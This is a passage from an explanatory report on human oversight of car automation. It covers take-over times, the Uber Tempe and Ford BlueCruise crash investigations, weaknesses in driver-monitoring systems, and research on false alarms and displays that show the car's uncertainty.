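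In the 2026 experiment with the motorcycle, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 drivers reacted sooner when they steered together with the automation than when they had to take the wheel back from it. The failures did not surprise them, because they had been warned that the system might cause collisions and it failed on every automated run. The researchers also detected the start of a reaction differently in the two conditions, which may account for some of the gap. Slower reactions were associated with a slightly stronger feeling of having enough control, so that feeling may be a poor guide to how quickly a driver will respond.

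### From seconds to metres

Suppose that a car is travelling at 110 km/h towards a barrier that the automation has not detected. With hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², the car needs about 67 metres to stop, so the driver has to begin braking before the car is that close. The time available depends on how far away the barrier becomes visible:

| Barrier becomes visible at | Time until the car reaches it | Time left to start braking |
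|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 2.3 s | 0.1 s |
| 100 m | 3.3 s | 1.1 s |
| 150 m | 4.9 s | 2.7 s |
| 200 m | 6.5 s | 4.4 s |
| 300 m | 9.8 s | 7.6 s |

If the barrier comes into view at 150 metres, a driver with the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds stops just short of it, while one who takes 4 seconds hits it at about 84 km/h. A driver who looks down for two seconds just as it appears has only 0.7 seconds after looking up to take over and still stop in time. The 2.7-second average is optimistic here because it comes largely from experiments in which drivers received a signal to take over.

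Drivers have much more time to respond to hazards at lower speeds. In *From Awareness to Intent*, the first clues to hidden hazards, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car, became visible at about 50 to 70 metres. At 50 km/h, a driver who sees a clue at 50 metres can take up to 2.6 seconds to start braking and still stop within that distance. At 110 km/h, the car could not stop within 50 metres even if the driver braked immediately.

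Steering around the barrier may take less distance than stopping, but the next lane has to be free. A driver who has been watching traffic may already know whether it is, while one who has just looked up from a phone has to check first or swerve without knowing.

A request gives the driver more time if the car detects the problem early. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulated car asked drivers to take over 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. At 110 km/h, the car is then 214 metres away and the driver has 4.8 seconds to start braking, which is enough for a driver with an average take-over time but not for the slowest drivers. Participants received nine requests, each after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, so they had little time to forget that one was coming.

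### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel, employed by Uber to monitor the system and intervene if necessary.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and reclassified her several times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

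The operator was looking down at a phone playing a television show and looked up about one second before impact. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Several of Uber's decisions made a lapse more likely, or more dangerous when it happened. The company had put two people in each test car but reduced this to one a few months before the crash, so nobody else was there to notice that the operator was looking at a phone. Cameras recorded the inside of the car, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. The operator had also driven the same route in automated mode 73 times, and so had plenty of experience of the system working on that road.

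Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, because Uber's radar might interfere with them. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with these systems on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency before it acted. The company relied on the operator to respond during that second, but the car gave no alert until the second had passed. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about four metres from Herzberg.

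The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor oversight and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a system that monitored operators' attention in real time.

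## Do driver monitoring and attention reminders work?

Cars with partial automation have driver monitoring systems, as Uber's test cars did after the Tempe crash. These systems judge whether the driver is attentive and give alerts if not. They change what drivers do with their hands and eyes, but in two fatal crashes in 2024, the system rated the driver attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

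### Hands and eyes

The older method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A driver who holds the wheel usually pushes slightly against the car's steering. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car issues a warning to hold the wheel. In the hands-required mode of the Ford Mustang Mach-E, the first warning appears after 15 seconds.

Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or hang a weight on the wheel. The sensor can also miss a hand that is there. Quartz reports that in IIHS's month-long trial with a Tesla, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during roughly half of the alerts but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Early systems allowed long periods without detected torque. Before a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes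 of the trip, and the sensor registered torque for 25 seconds of that time.

The newer method uses a camera. The Mach-E's camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments, the centre screen or the footwell. Only the windshield counts as attentive. According to the NTSB's March 2026 report on the two crashes, the alerts escalate as follows:

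1. After 5 seconds of looking away without a break, the driver gets a message on the instrument panel and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes 3 seconds later.
2. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
3. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if the lane lines are not visible.

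A look at the windshield resets the 5-second timer, and 0.2 seconds is usually long enough.

Neither method can measure whether the driver has noticed a hazard, understood it or decided to act. On Volvo's test track, warnings kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Ford's camera system is not designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only when the driver is steering.

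### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

A man was driving home to Houston at night with his hands off the wheel, using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation. He was following directions to a charging station when his Mach-E hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither its driver nor the car had braked or steered. The Honda's driver had about four times the legal blood alcohol limit in Texas, which may explain why he had stopped, but investigators could not establish the reason.

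The Honda was not hard to see. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Another driver had come upon it seconds earlier and changed lanes in time. The Ford's automatic emergency braking was on but did not react, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current radar and camera systems to respond to a stationary car at night at that speed.

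The camera system did give alerts, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. Each meant that the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8. It then gave no alert in the last 5 seconds, for which the NTSB's analysis lists where he looked. The distances assume a constant speed, and the timer column counts from the start of the table:

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Honda at the start | Looking at | For | Timer at the end |
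|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 167 m | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 120 m | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 107 m | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 53 m | Road | 0.4 s | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 40 m | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | 7 m | Road | 0.2 s | 0 |

He spent 4 of the 5 seconds looking at the screen, but the timer kept returning to zero. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Under the same rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for an hour without an alert, even though their eyes would be off the road 96% of the time.

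None of the three glances at the screen was unusual, and all were shorter than 2 seconds, the longest that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, recommends for in-car devices. The problem was that the driver looked at the road too briefly between them. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about 80 metres to stop, so the last chance to stop in time came 2.4 seconds before impact, in the middle of the second glance at the screen. Between 5 seconds before impact and that point, he had looked at the road for only 0.4 seconds.

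People can sometimes recognise a road hazard that quickly, but mainly when they expect one. The NTSB cites a 2022 laboratory study by Anna Kosovicheva and colleagues, in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious. Stopped cars on a quiet highway are even rarer than the hazards in those clips.

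The driver later told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road". He had looked up three times in five seconds, so he may have believed this.

### Adding up the glances

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, has a stricter test for its top ratings. The system must alert the driver after a single look away of more than 3 seconds. It must also detect repeated shorter looks away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a look at the road of at least 2 seconds resets that count.

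Under the 3-second rule, the driver in San Antonio would have received his last alert 10 or 13 seconds before impact instead of 8, because the long look away that triggered Ford's second alert began 13 or 16 seconds before impact.

The effect of the 30-second rule is less certain. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this includes most of a glance that began earlier. At least 10 seconds do fall within the 30, which is just enough to break the rule. What matters is whether he would have broken it early enough for an alert to help. That depends on whether he ever looked at the road for 2 seconds at a stretch, and nobody has published his gaze between the alerts. If the looks away in the record were the only ones, there are three possibilities:

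| Did he look at the road for 2 seconds at a stretch? | When the total reaches 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| Not after the first alert | 8 seconds before impact, or earlier |
| Between the alerts, but not after the second | 2.6 seconds before impact if the second long look away lasted 8 seconds, and never if it lasted 5 |
| After the second alert | Never |

The count would have given him a useful warning only in the first case, and Ford's own alert came at 8 seconds anyway. So it isn't clear that adding up glances would have saved the Honda's driver.

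The 2-second reset might have made more difference, because it sets how long a driver has to look up before the system is satisfied. When the second alert sounded, the Honda was 267 metres away. As a car approaches a stationary object at constant speed, the object's image grows by this factor:

growth = time to impact at the start of the look ÷ time to impact at the end

The Honda's image would have grown by less than 3% (8 ÷ 7.8) during a 0.2-second look, but by a third (8 ÷ 6) during a 2-second look, making it much easier to recognise as a stopped car. After the longer look, the driver would still have had 3.6 seconds to start braking. However, drivers may not look for the full 2 seconds even when a system requires it.

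A stricter rule also risks more unnecessary alerts. In the 2024 road study by Linda Pipkorn and colleagues, people driving manually looked away from the road for an average of 7.4 seconds in every 30. That is not far below the 10-second limit, and some of those glances must have been useful, such as mirror checks. The reset protects these drivers from unnecessary alerts if they regularly look ahead for 2 seconds at a time.

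### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing on the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

The crash happened in a long-term work zone, where the speed limit was 45 mph instead of the usual 55. The Ford was travelling at about 72 mph. BlueCruise stays on in work zones unless the lanes are closed or too narrow, and these lanes were wide enough at 11 feet. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph. Ford offers cruise control that follows speed limits, but BlueCruise does not require it, and drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

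The NTSB estimates that the 23-year-old driver's blood alcohol level was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also detected cannabis. According to Newsday, prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had not yet come to trial.

The driver had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before the impact. In the last 5 seconds, the camera system recorded her gaze as fixed on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the only picture it saved, from 2 seconds before the impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone and had probably held it there to avoid alerts. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the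 phone.

Nobody can say how much a better monitoring system would have helped, because alcohol, speed and a phone were all involved. Even a sober driver might have had little time to react at 72 mph. Because of the road's bend and slope, a driver could see only about 5 seconds ahead at that speed, compared with almost 8 at the speed limit. A car ahead that swerved around the stopped cars may also have hidden them until shortly before the crash. The Ford recorded only the last 2 seconds of sensor data, so the investigators could not tell when the view cleared.

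### A phone in front of the road

The NTSB tested whether a driver could use a phone in this position without triggering an alert. On 21 November 2024, investigators sat a test driver in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. They adjusted the seat and wheel until the camera's view matched the picture from the crash. The driver then looked at a series of targets while a screen showed how the system classified each look.

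When the driver looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the system classified the look as "Instruments", which would start the timer. When the driver held a phone there and looked at it, the system classified the look as "Front Windshield", whether the phone was upright or sideways. This is probably because a 6-inch phone on top of the wheel rises into the driver's view of the road, so the driver's eyes point in the same direction when reading the screen as when watching traffic. The camera faces the driver from below and cannot see what is between the wheel and the windshield.

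The test used only one driver, who was 3 inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that the system can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road, but not that it did so that night. A better gaze tracker would not necessarily solve the problem, because the direction of gaze was nearly right. The system needs to detect the phone or the hands holding it. Euro NCAP's protocol requires systems to detect phone use, including when the driver holds the phone against the upper left or right of the wheel.

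According to KVIA, Ford noted that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The timer and the camera worked as Ford had designed them to, but the NTSB objected to the design. It recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and time alerts to keep glances away short.

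### What do reminders teach drivers?

The clearest evidence on how people adapt to reminders comes from IIHS's Tesla trial, in which Autopilot used torque on the steering wheel to measure attention. Drivers got an initial reminder every 3.2 miles on average, or about every 3 minutes at 65 mph. They responded in about 3 seconds, usually by nudging the wheel, according to Malay Mail (2024).

Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders rose 26%, while the rate of escalation to stronger warnings fell 64%. Quartz also reports that drivers took their hands off the wheel sooner after a reminder stopped. Only 16 alerts in the trial escalated to locking the driver out of Autopilot.

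The fall in escalations is better explained by drivers learning to silence the reminder than by their becoming more attentive. They set off more first reminders, and Mueller and colleagues found that their eyes were on the road about as much in the fourth week as in the first. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the institute's president, David Harkey, says that drivers who learn that attention "means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that.

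The trial had no group without reminders, so it cannot show whether these drivers would have looked away more without them. On Volvo's test track, drivers who got warnings for looking away watched the road more than those who got none. The warned drivers had also received more instruction, but the difference suggests that a reminder works better when it responds to the behaviour it is meant to change. Drivers respond to a torque reminder by moving their hands. Camera reminders require them to look at the road, but the driver in San Antonio looked for only 0.4 seconds at a time.

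Reminders may also do little to change what people believe about their cars. In an IIHS survey of regular users of partial automation from three manufacturers, the share comfortable treating their system as self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% by manufacturer. Users of all three systems thought it was safer to do other things with the system on than while driving manually.

### Do reminders prevent crashes?

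The evidence on how reminders affect crashes is much weaker than the evidence on how they affect glances. In manual driving, looking away from the road for long periods raises the risk of a crash, so reminders that shorten those periods should help. It is hard to measure how much they help because serious crashes are rare.

Suppose that cars in partial automation have one serious crash per million miles, and that better monitoring would prevent a fifth of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 350 million miles of driving with each version of the system. Fourteen drivers would cover only a tiny fraction of that distance in a month. Carmakers could make the comparison when a software update changes their reminders, if they recorded enough about the crashes before and after the update.

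Records of these crashes are currently poor. US law does not require cars to record their driver alerts or whether partial automation was on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports with NHTSA of crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total, while Ford filed 35. The NTSB attributes much of the gap to Tesla's cars reporting crashes automatically. Differences between manufacturers' totals would therefore reflect how crashes are reported more than how well the reminders work.

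Crash rates for partial automation don't show whether reminders work either, because they combine the effect of the reminders with the effect of the automation that makes them necessary. A good safety record tends to overstate how well reminders work, while crash investigations tend to understate it because there is no crash to investigate when a reminder makes a driver look up in time.

The two Ford crashes show where reminders can fail. In both cases the driver received an alert less than 30 seconds before the impact and evidently responded to the alerts, because neither car went on to brake by itself. In San Antonio, the second alert sounded when the Honda should already have been in view, but it did not hold the driver's attention for long enough.

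### Who sets the rules?

By late 2026, Europe had binding rules on monitoring drivers, while the United States relied mainly on ratings and recommendations:

| Rule or rating | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Compulsory for new models since 2024 and for all new cars since July 2026 | Monitoring gaze and warning distracted drivers, in manual driving as well as partial automation |
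| UN Regulation 171 | In force since September 2024 in countries that apply it, which do not include the US | Approval of partial automation, including how it monitors drivers and escalates warnings |
| Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol | Voluntary, but necessary for top ratings | Long looks away, accumulated short ones, and phone use |
| IIHS safeguard ratings | Voluntary, since 2024 | Gaze tracking, objects in the hands, and tricks such as a weight on the wheel |
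| US federal standard | None | |

Ratings can put pressure on manufacturers, since few want a bad one. The car news site Motor1 reports that nearly all of the 14 manufacturers that IIHS assessed received poor ratings for driver monitoring. But a relatively good rating does not mean a system is adequate. Both IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors.

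The NTSB can investigate and recommend, but only NHTSA can set a national standard for cars. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on a standard for driver monitoring, but SAE showed little interest. NHTSA has continued its own research and presented some early results in November 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that don't have the weaknesses of Ford's.

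In 2021 Congress ordered the government to require technology against impaired driving in all new cars, with a final rule due by November 2024. That rule is also late; NHTSA had not issued it when the NTSB completed its report. A system that detected alcohol and limited the car's operation would have addressed the Philadelphia crash more directly than any rule about drivers' glances.

### Asleep in a Tesla

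In August 2026, *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) described owners who posted videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television while the car drove. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable partial automation, still requires the driver's attention. The following month, a Democratic congressman urged the government to act, according to *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026).

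The congressman, Raja Krishnamoorthi, cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people asleep at the wheel of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether Tesla's monitoring still works when something covers the cabin camera, or when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat, according to a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting, 凤凰网's *大量特斯拉车主开着FSD在路上睡觉 美众议员致信交通部要求制止* (2026). Tesla had already recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to strengthen its monitoring of drivers using Autopilot.

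Forty-three videos cannot show how common this is among millions of cars, and some may be staged. If they are genuine, they show that drivers can defeat the monitoring. This matters more when a driver is asleep than when one glances at a screen, because a sleeping driver cannot correct a silent failure.

In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said on X that a new version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. This could make reminders less annoying on an empty road, where drivers learn to ignore or silence them. But the software would then determine when the driver needs to watch. If it fails to detect a stopped car, it may also allow texting.

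## Can displays and alarms show when automation may be wrong?

A car that lets its driver text when the road seems clear needs a way to detect when it may be wrong about the road. Software can warn only of uncertainty that it can calculate, for example by comparing two sensors or measuring how much fog weakens a signal. When the barrier went up on Mill Lane, the app listed the road as open and had no data to contradict that. The Turkish Airlines altimeter gave −8 feet as a valid reading. Ford's camera rated the driver in Philadelphia attentive with high confidence, and displaying that confidence would only have made the error more convincing.

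Designers can sound an alarm when the evidence of a problem passes a threshold, continuously display the level of uncertainty, or display what the automation has detected and let the person find the error. Only the last can help when the automation has no evidence of a problem.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate alarm is usually false if the event it warns of is rare enough. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this argument to cars. The share of alarms that are true is:

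(hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a collision is imminent in one of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A warning system detects 99% of these cases and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other minutes. Someone who drives for an hour a day would get a true alarm about every four and a half years and a false one about every 17 days, so only about 1% of the alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to roughly one in 100,000 minutes.

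These alarms are still informative. The chance of a collision is about 1 in 100 after an alarm, compared with 1 in 100,000 overall, which easily justifies a glance at the road. Silence is even more informative, because only about 1 in 10 million silent minutes precedes a collision. But drivers learn from experience, and nearly every alarm they hear is false.

Air traffic controllers also receive many false or unnecessary alerts. Their software gives a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts, and 91% of low-altitude warnings, were nuisances at US centres that handle aircraft en route. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from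 11 months in West African upper airspace and classified 313 as false.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguished compliance with an alarm, which means acting when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events only reliance.

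Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge. To tell whether the gauge was out of range, they had to do some mental arithmetic. Each student completed 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. Some students had no aid, and the others had one of three spoken alarms:

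| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s |

The alarm's misses had the effects the theory predicts. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded to it as quickly as those with the perfect alarm, but they did worse at tracking because they kept checking the gauge. They caught almost all of the failures the alarm missed.

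False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct one, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked poorly while the alarm was silent, although its silence was always correct. They would have done better with no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may stop trusting the whole system because false alarms are so noticeable, or may check the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster.

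With about eight students in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects, and the alarm was wrong in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. A more moderate bias towards false alarms can help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a traffic display that warned of approaching aircraft while they did a tracking task similar to flying. When the alert threshold produced four false alarms for every miss, instead of equal numbers of each, pilots complied less with the alerts but judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. A slower response could be more accurate because the other aircraft's path became clearer with time, an advantage that disappears when a car is three seconds from an obstacle.

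### Do people stop responding?

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to ignore an alarm that is often false. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, looked for it with short dashcam videos. In their first experiment, 46 drivers had to say whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Every video contained a hazard, and in 80% of the videos with warnings switched on, three beeps sounded at about the time it appeared. Drivers responded faster with the beeps, by roughly 0.4 seconds when the beeps came half a second before the hazard, and beeps that came a tenth of a second after it also helped.

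In the second experiment, half of the videos contained no hazard, so the beeps could be false alarms. The earlier benefit disappeared, and 48 new drivers detected hazards no faster with beeps than without them, whether the beeps were right in 80% or 50% of the videos.

False alarms are a likely reason, but the second experiment also made hazards rarer and changed the task. The drivers were watching the screen with nothing else to do and located 93% of hazards correctly, so a warning could not improve their performance much. A driver looking at a phone might benefit much more. Song and Wolfe also cite studies of police-reported crashes in which forward collision warnings reduced crash rates, so warnings in real cars can be useful even if most of them are false. In an on-road study they cite, drivers with these warnings reacted sooner when they got too close to the car ahead, but also tended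 to follow more closely.

Evidence from air traffic control also suggests that false alarms do not always reduce compliance. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Many had acted before the alert sounded. They were already watching the aircraft, so they could judge an alert almost immediately and did not depend on it to learn about the conflict.

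This suggests that a false alarm does less harm when the person can easily check it, which a crew cannot do with a terrain warning at night or in cloud.

### Alarms with more than two levels

Instead of choosing one threshold, designers can use a likelihood alarm, which has several levels, such as yellow for a possible problem and red for a probable one. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three versions in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students calculated orders for chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers that the system had flagged. They had five seconds for each decision and no information except the alert.

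Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. Each version flagged 68, so only the colours differed. The last two columns are estimates, calculated from the share of alerts of each colour that were true:

| Version | Alerts students acted on | Faulty containers repaired | Good containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | All 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 18 | 10 |
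| Red, amber and yellow | All 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 | 9 |

The extra colours helped students avoid unnecessary repairs but did not significantly reduce the number of faulty containers they missed. Even with four states, including green, students left about a third of the faulty containers unrepaired. Some of these had triggered the yellow warnings that students had learned to ignore.

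Ignoring yellow warnings was sensible in this game. Students lost two points for either a missed fault or an unnecessary repair, so a repair was worthwhile only if the container was more likely than not to be faulty, and at most 29% of yellow warnings were true. On the road, a miss does far more harm than a needless glance, so a driver should respond even to a yellow warning that is rarely true. But drivers might learn to ignore it, as the students did.

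Where the thresholds are set may also matter more than the number of levels. The students with three colours treated yellow almost like green, so a single alarm that sounded only for the amber and red cases might have worked as well. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a third alert level for pilots. In their first experiment, the graded alert sped up responses when the tracking task was easy but slowed them when it was hard, when pilots most need help.

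### Displaying the car's uncertainty

Unlike an alarm, which interrupts, an uncertainty display is there all the time, so a driver can prepare before anything goes wrong. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers in a simulator a simple drawing of an uncertain face on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear. Drivers who had the symbol kept a larger time margin to a collision when the automation failed. They also knew more about the system's limits, trusted it more and accepted it more readily.

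A study by Tove Helldin and colleagues, also from 2013, used seven bars to show the car's confidence. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but took over faster. This is an efficient use of attention if the bars are accurate, but if they are high when the car has misread the road, the same habit leaves the driver looking away when they need to be watching it.

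In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues measured both the benefits and drawbacks of such a display. Thirty-four people spent 20 minutes in a simulated car with conditional automation that drove along a motorway at 70 mph. They searched for targets on a tablet while fog came and went. Half also had an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The screen flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. At the end, in thick fog, the car signalled the driver to take over 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

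| Measure | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision after the request | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Take-over time | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The difference in take-over time could easily be due to chance, but drivers with the heartbeat avoided the vehicle with more time to spare and steered less violently. They were more aware of their surroundings because they had started watching the road before the request. When the fog thickened, they shifted 22 percentage points of their attention from the tablet to the road. The other drivers could also see the fog through the windscreen, but did not significantly change where they looked.

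The heartbeat also took attention away from the road. Before the request, drivers spent about 12% of their time looking at it. They reported more effort, disliked having to keep checking the display, and found fewer targets on the tablet even in clear air. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking it for long, and cite earlier research in which people who monitored an uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. The display gives drivers who struggle to monitor reliable automation a second thing to monitor, which is also uneventful most of the time. The researchers propose displays that people can notice from the corner of the eye.

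More importantly, the experiment could not show how drivers respond when the display is wrong. The experimenters set the displayed heartbeat directly from the visibility, and the failure came when the heartbeat was at its maximum. The car also announced the failure. An unannounced failure on a clear day, with the heartbeat at 50, would test whether drivers had learned to watch the road or only the display.

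### What the car has detected and where it plans to go

If a car does not know that it has missed something, a display can still reveal the error by marking everything the car has detected. A pedestrian without a mark is then a pedestrian the car may not have noticed. The 2026 experiment in *From Awareness to Intent* tested this idea with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. A simulated head-up display, which places images over the driver's view of the road, had four versions with 12 drivers each:

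- no extra information
- labelled boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that the car had detected
- a green line along the path the car planned to take over the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance
- the boxes and the path together

Half of the drivers in each group drove by day and half by night. Each drove a city loop with six failures, none of which set off an alarm. The failures occurred at hazards such as a roadworks zone, a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. In each failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both.

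Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events counted in the paper. The display version had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more, and drivers acted about a second earlier when the hazard was visible from the start.

The case for the displays rests on an indirect effect. Drivers with the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers with no extra information, and drivers who rated their awareness higher were more likely to take over. In a statistical model linking these steps, all three displays had a significant indirect benefit. But, as on Volvo's test track, drivers gave their ratings after each event, so a successful take-over may have raised the rating rather than resulted from greater awareness. For the green line alone, the estimated direct effect (−0.34) almost exactly cancelled the estimated indirect benefit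 (0.33). Neither the direct effect nor the difference between the two is precise, but these estimates give no reason to expect that the line by itself produced more take-overs.

The line did make drivers trust the car more. Average trust was 16 points higher with the line than with no information, and 21 points higher with the line and boxes. Answers ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings after events in which the car failed. On Volvo's test track, all the drivers who crashed had high trust, so a display that raises trust without improving take-overs could make an expectation mismatch worse.

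Drivers who saw both the boxes and the line rated their awareness lower than drivers who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the display was cluttered. This is a problem for designers because the boxes and the line expose different errors. A missing box shows that the car has not detected an obstacle. If the car has detected the obstacle but will not brake for it, the driver sees a reassuring box, and only the planned path shows the problem.

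A missing box is also a weak cue, like the missing runway lights at San Francisco. The driver has to see the pedestrian first and then notice that there is no box. On a busy street, the boxes around everything else may draw the driver's attention away from a pedestrian who doesn't have one.

The groups were small, and the researchers calculated that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. Every driver had also practised with a silent failure and then experienced six more in a single session. Drivers who go for months without a silent failure might stop comparing the boxes with the road. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved responses to silent failures, so the idea is worth testing with more drivers and a single failure late in a long drive.

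### Showing the evidence

The boxes work by showing the car's interpretation of the scene alongside the scene itself. Other automation could similarly display the information behind its output. In a control-room simulation, Wiczorek and Manzey let some participants check alarms against the raw data (*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, 2014). Checking improved their decisions about both graded and ungraded alarms. It harmed their other work when the alarms were ungraded but not when they were graded, presumably because participants could reserve checks for the doubtful cases. Combining graded alarms with access to the raw data produced the best results.

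That experiment tested checking after an alarm. The following map and cockpit designs are proposals for applying the same principle when there may be no alarm.

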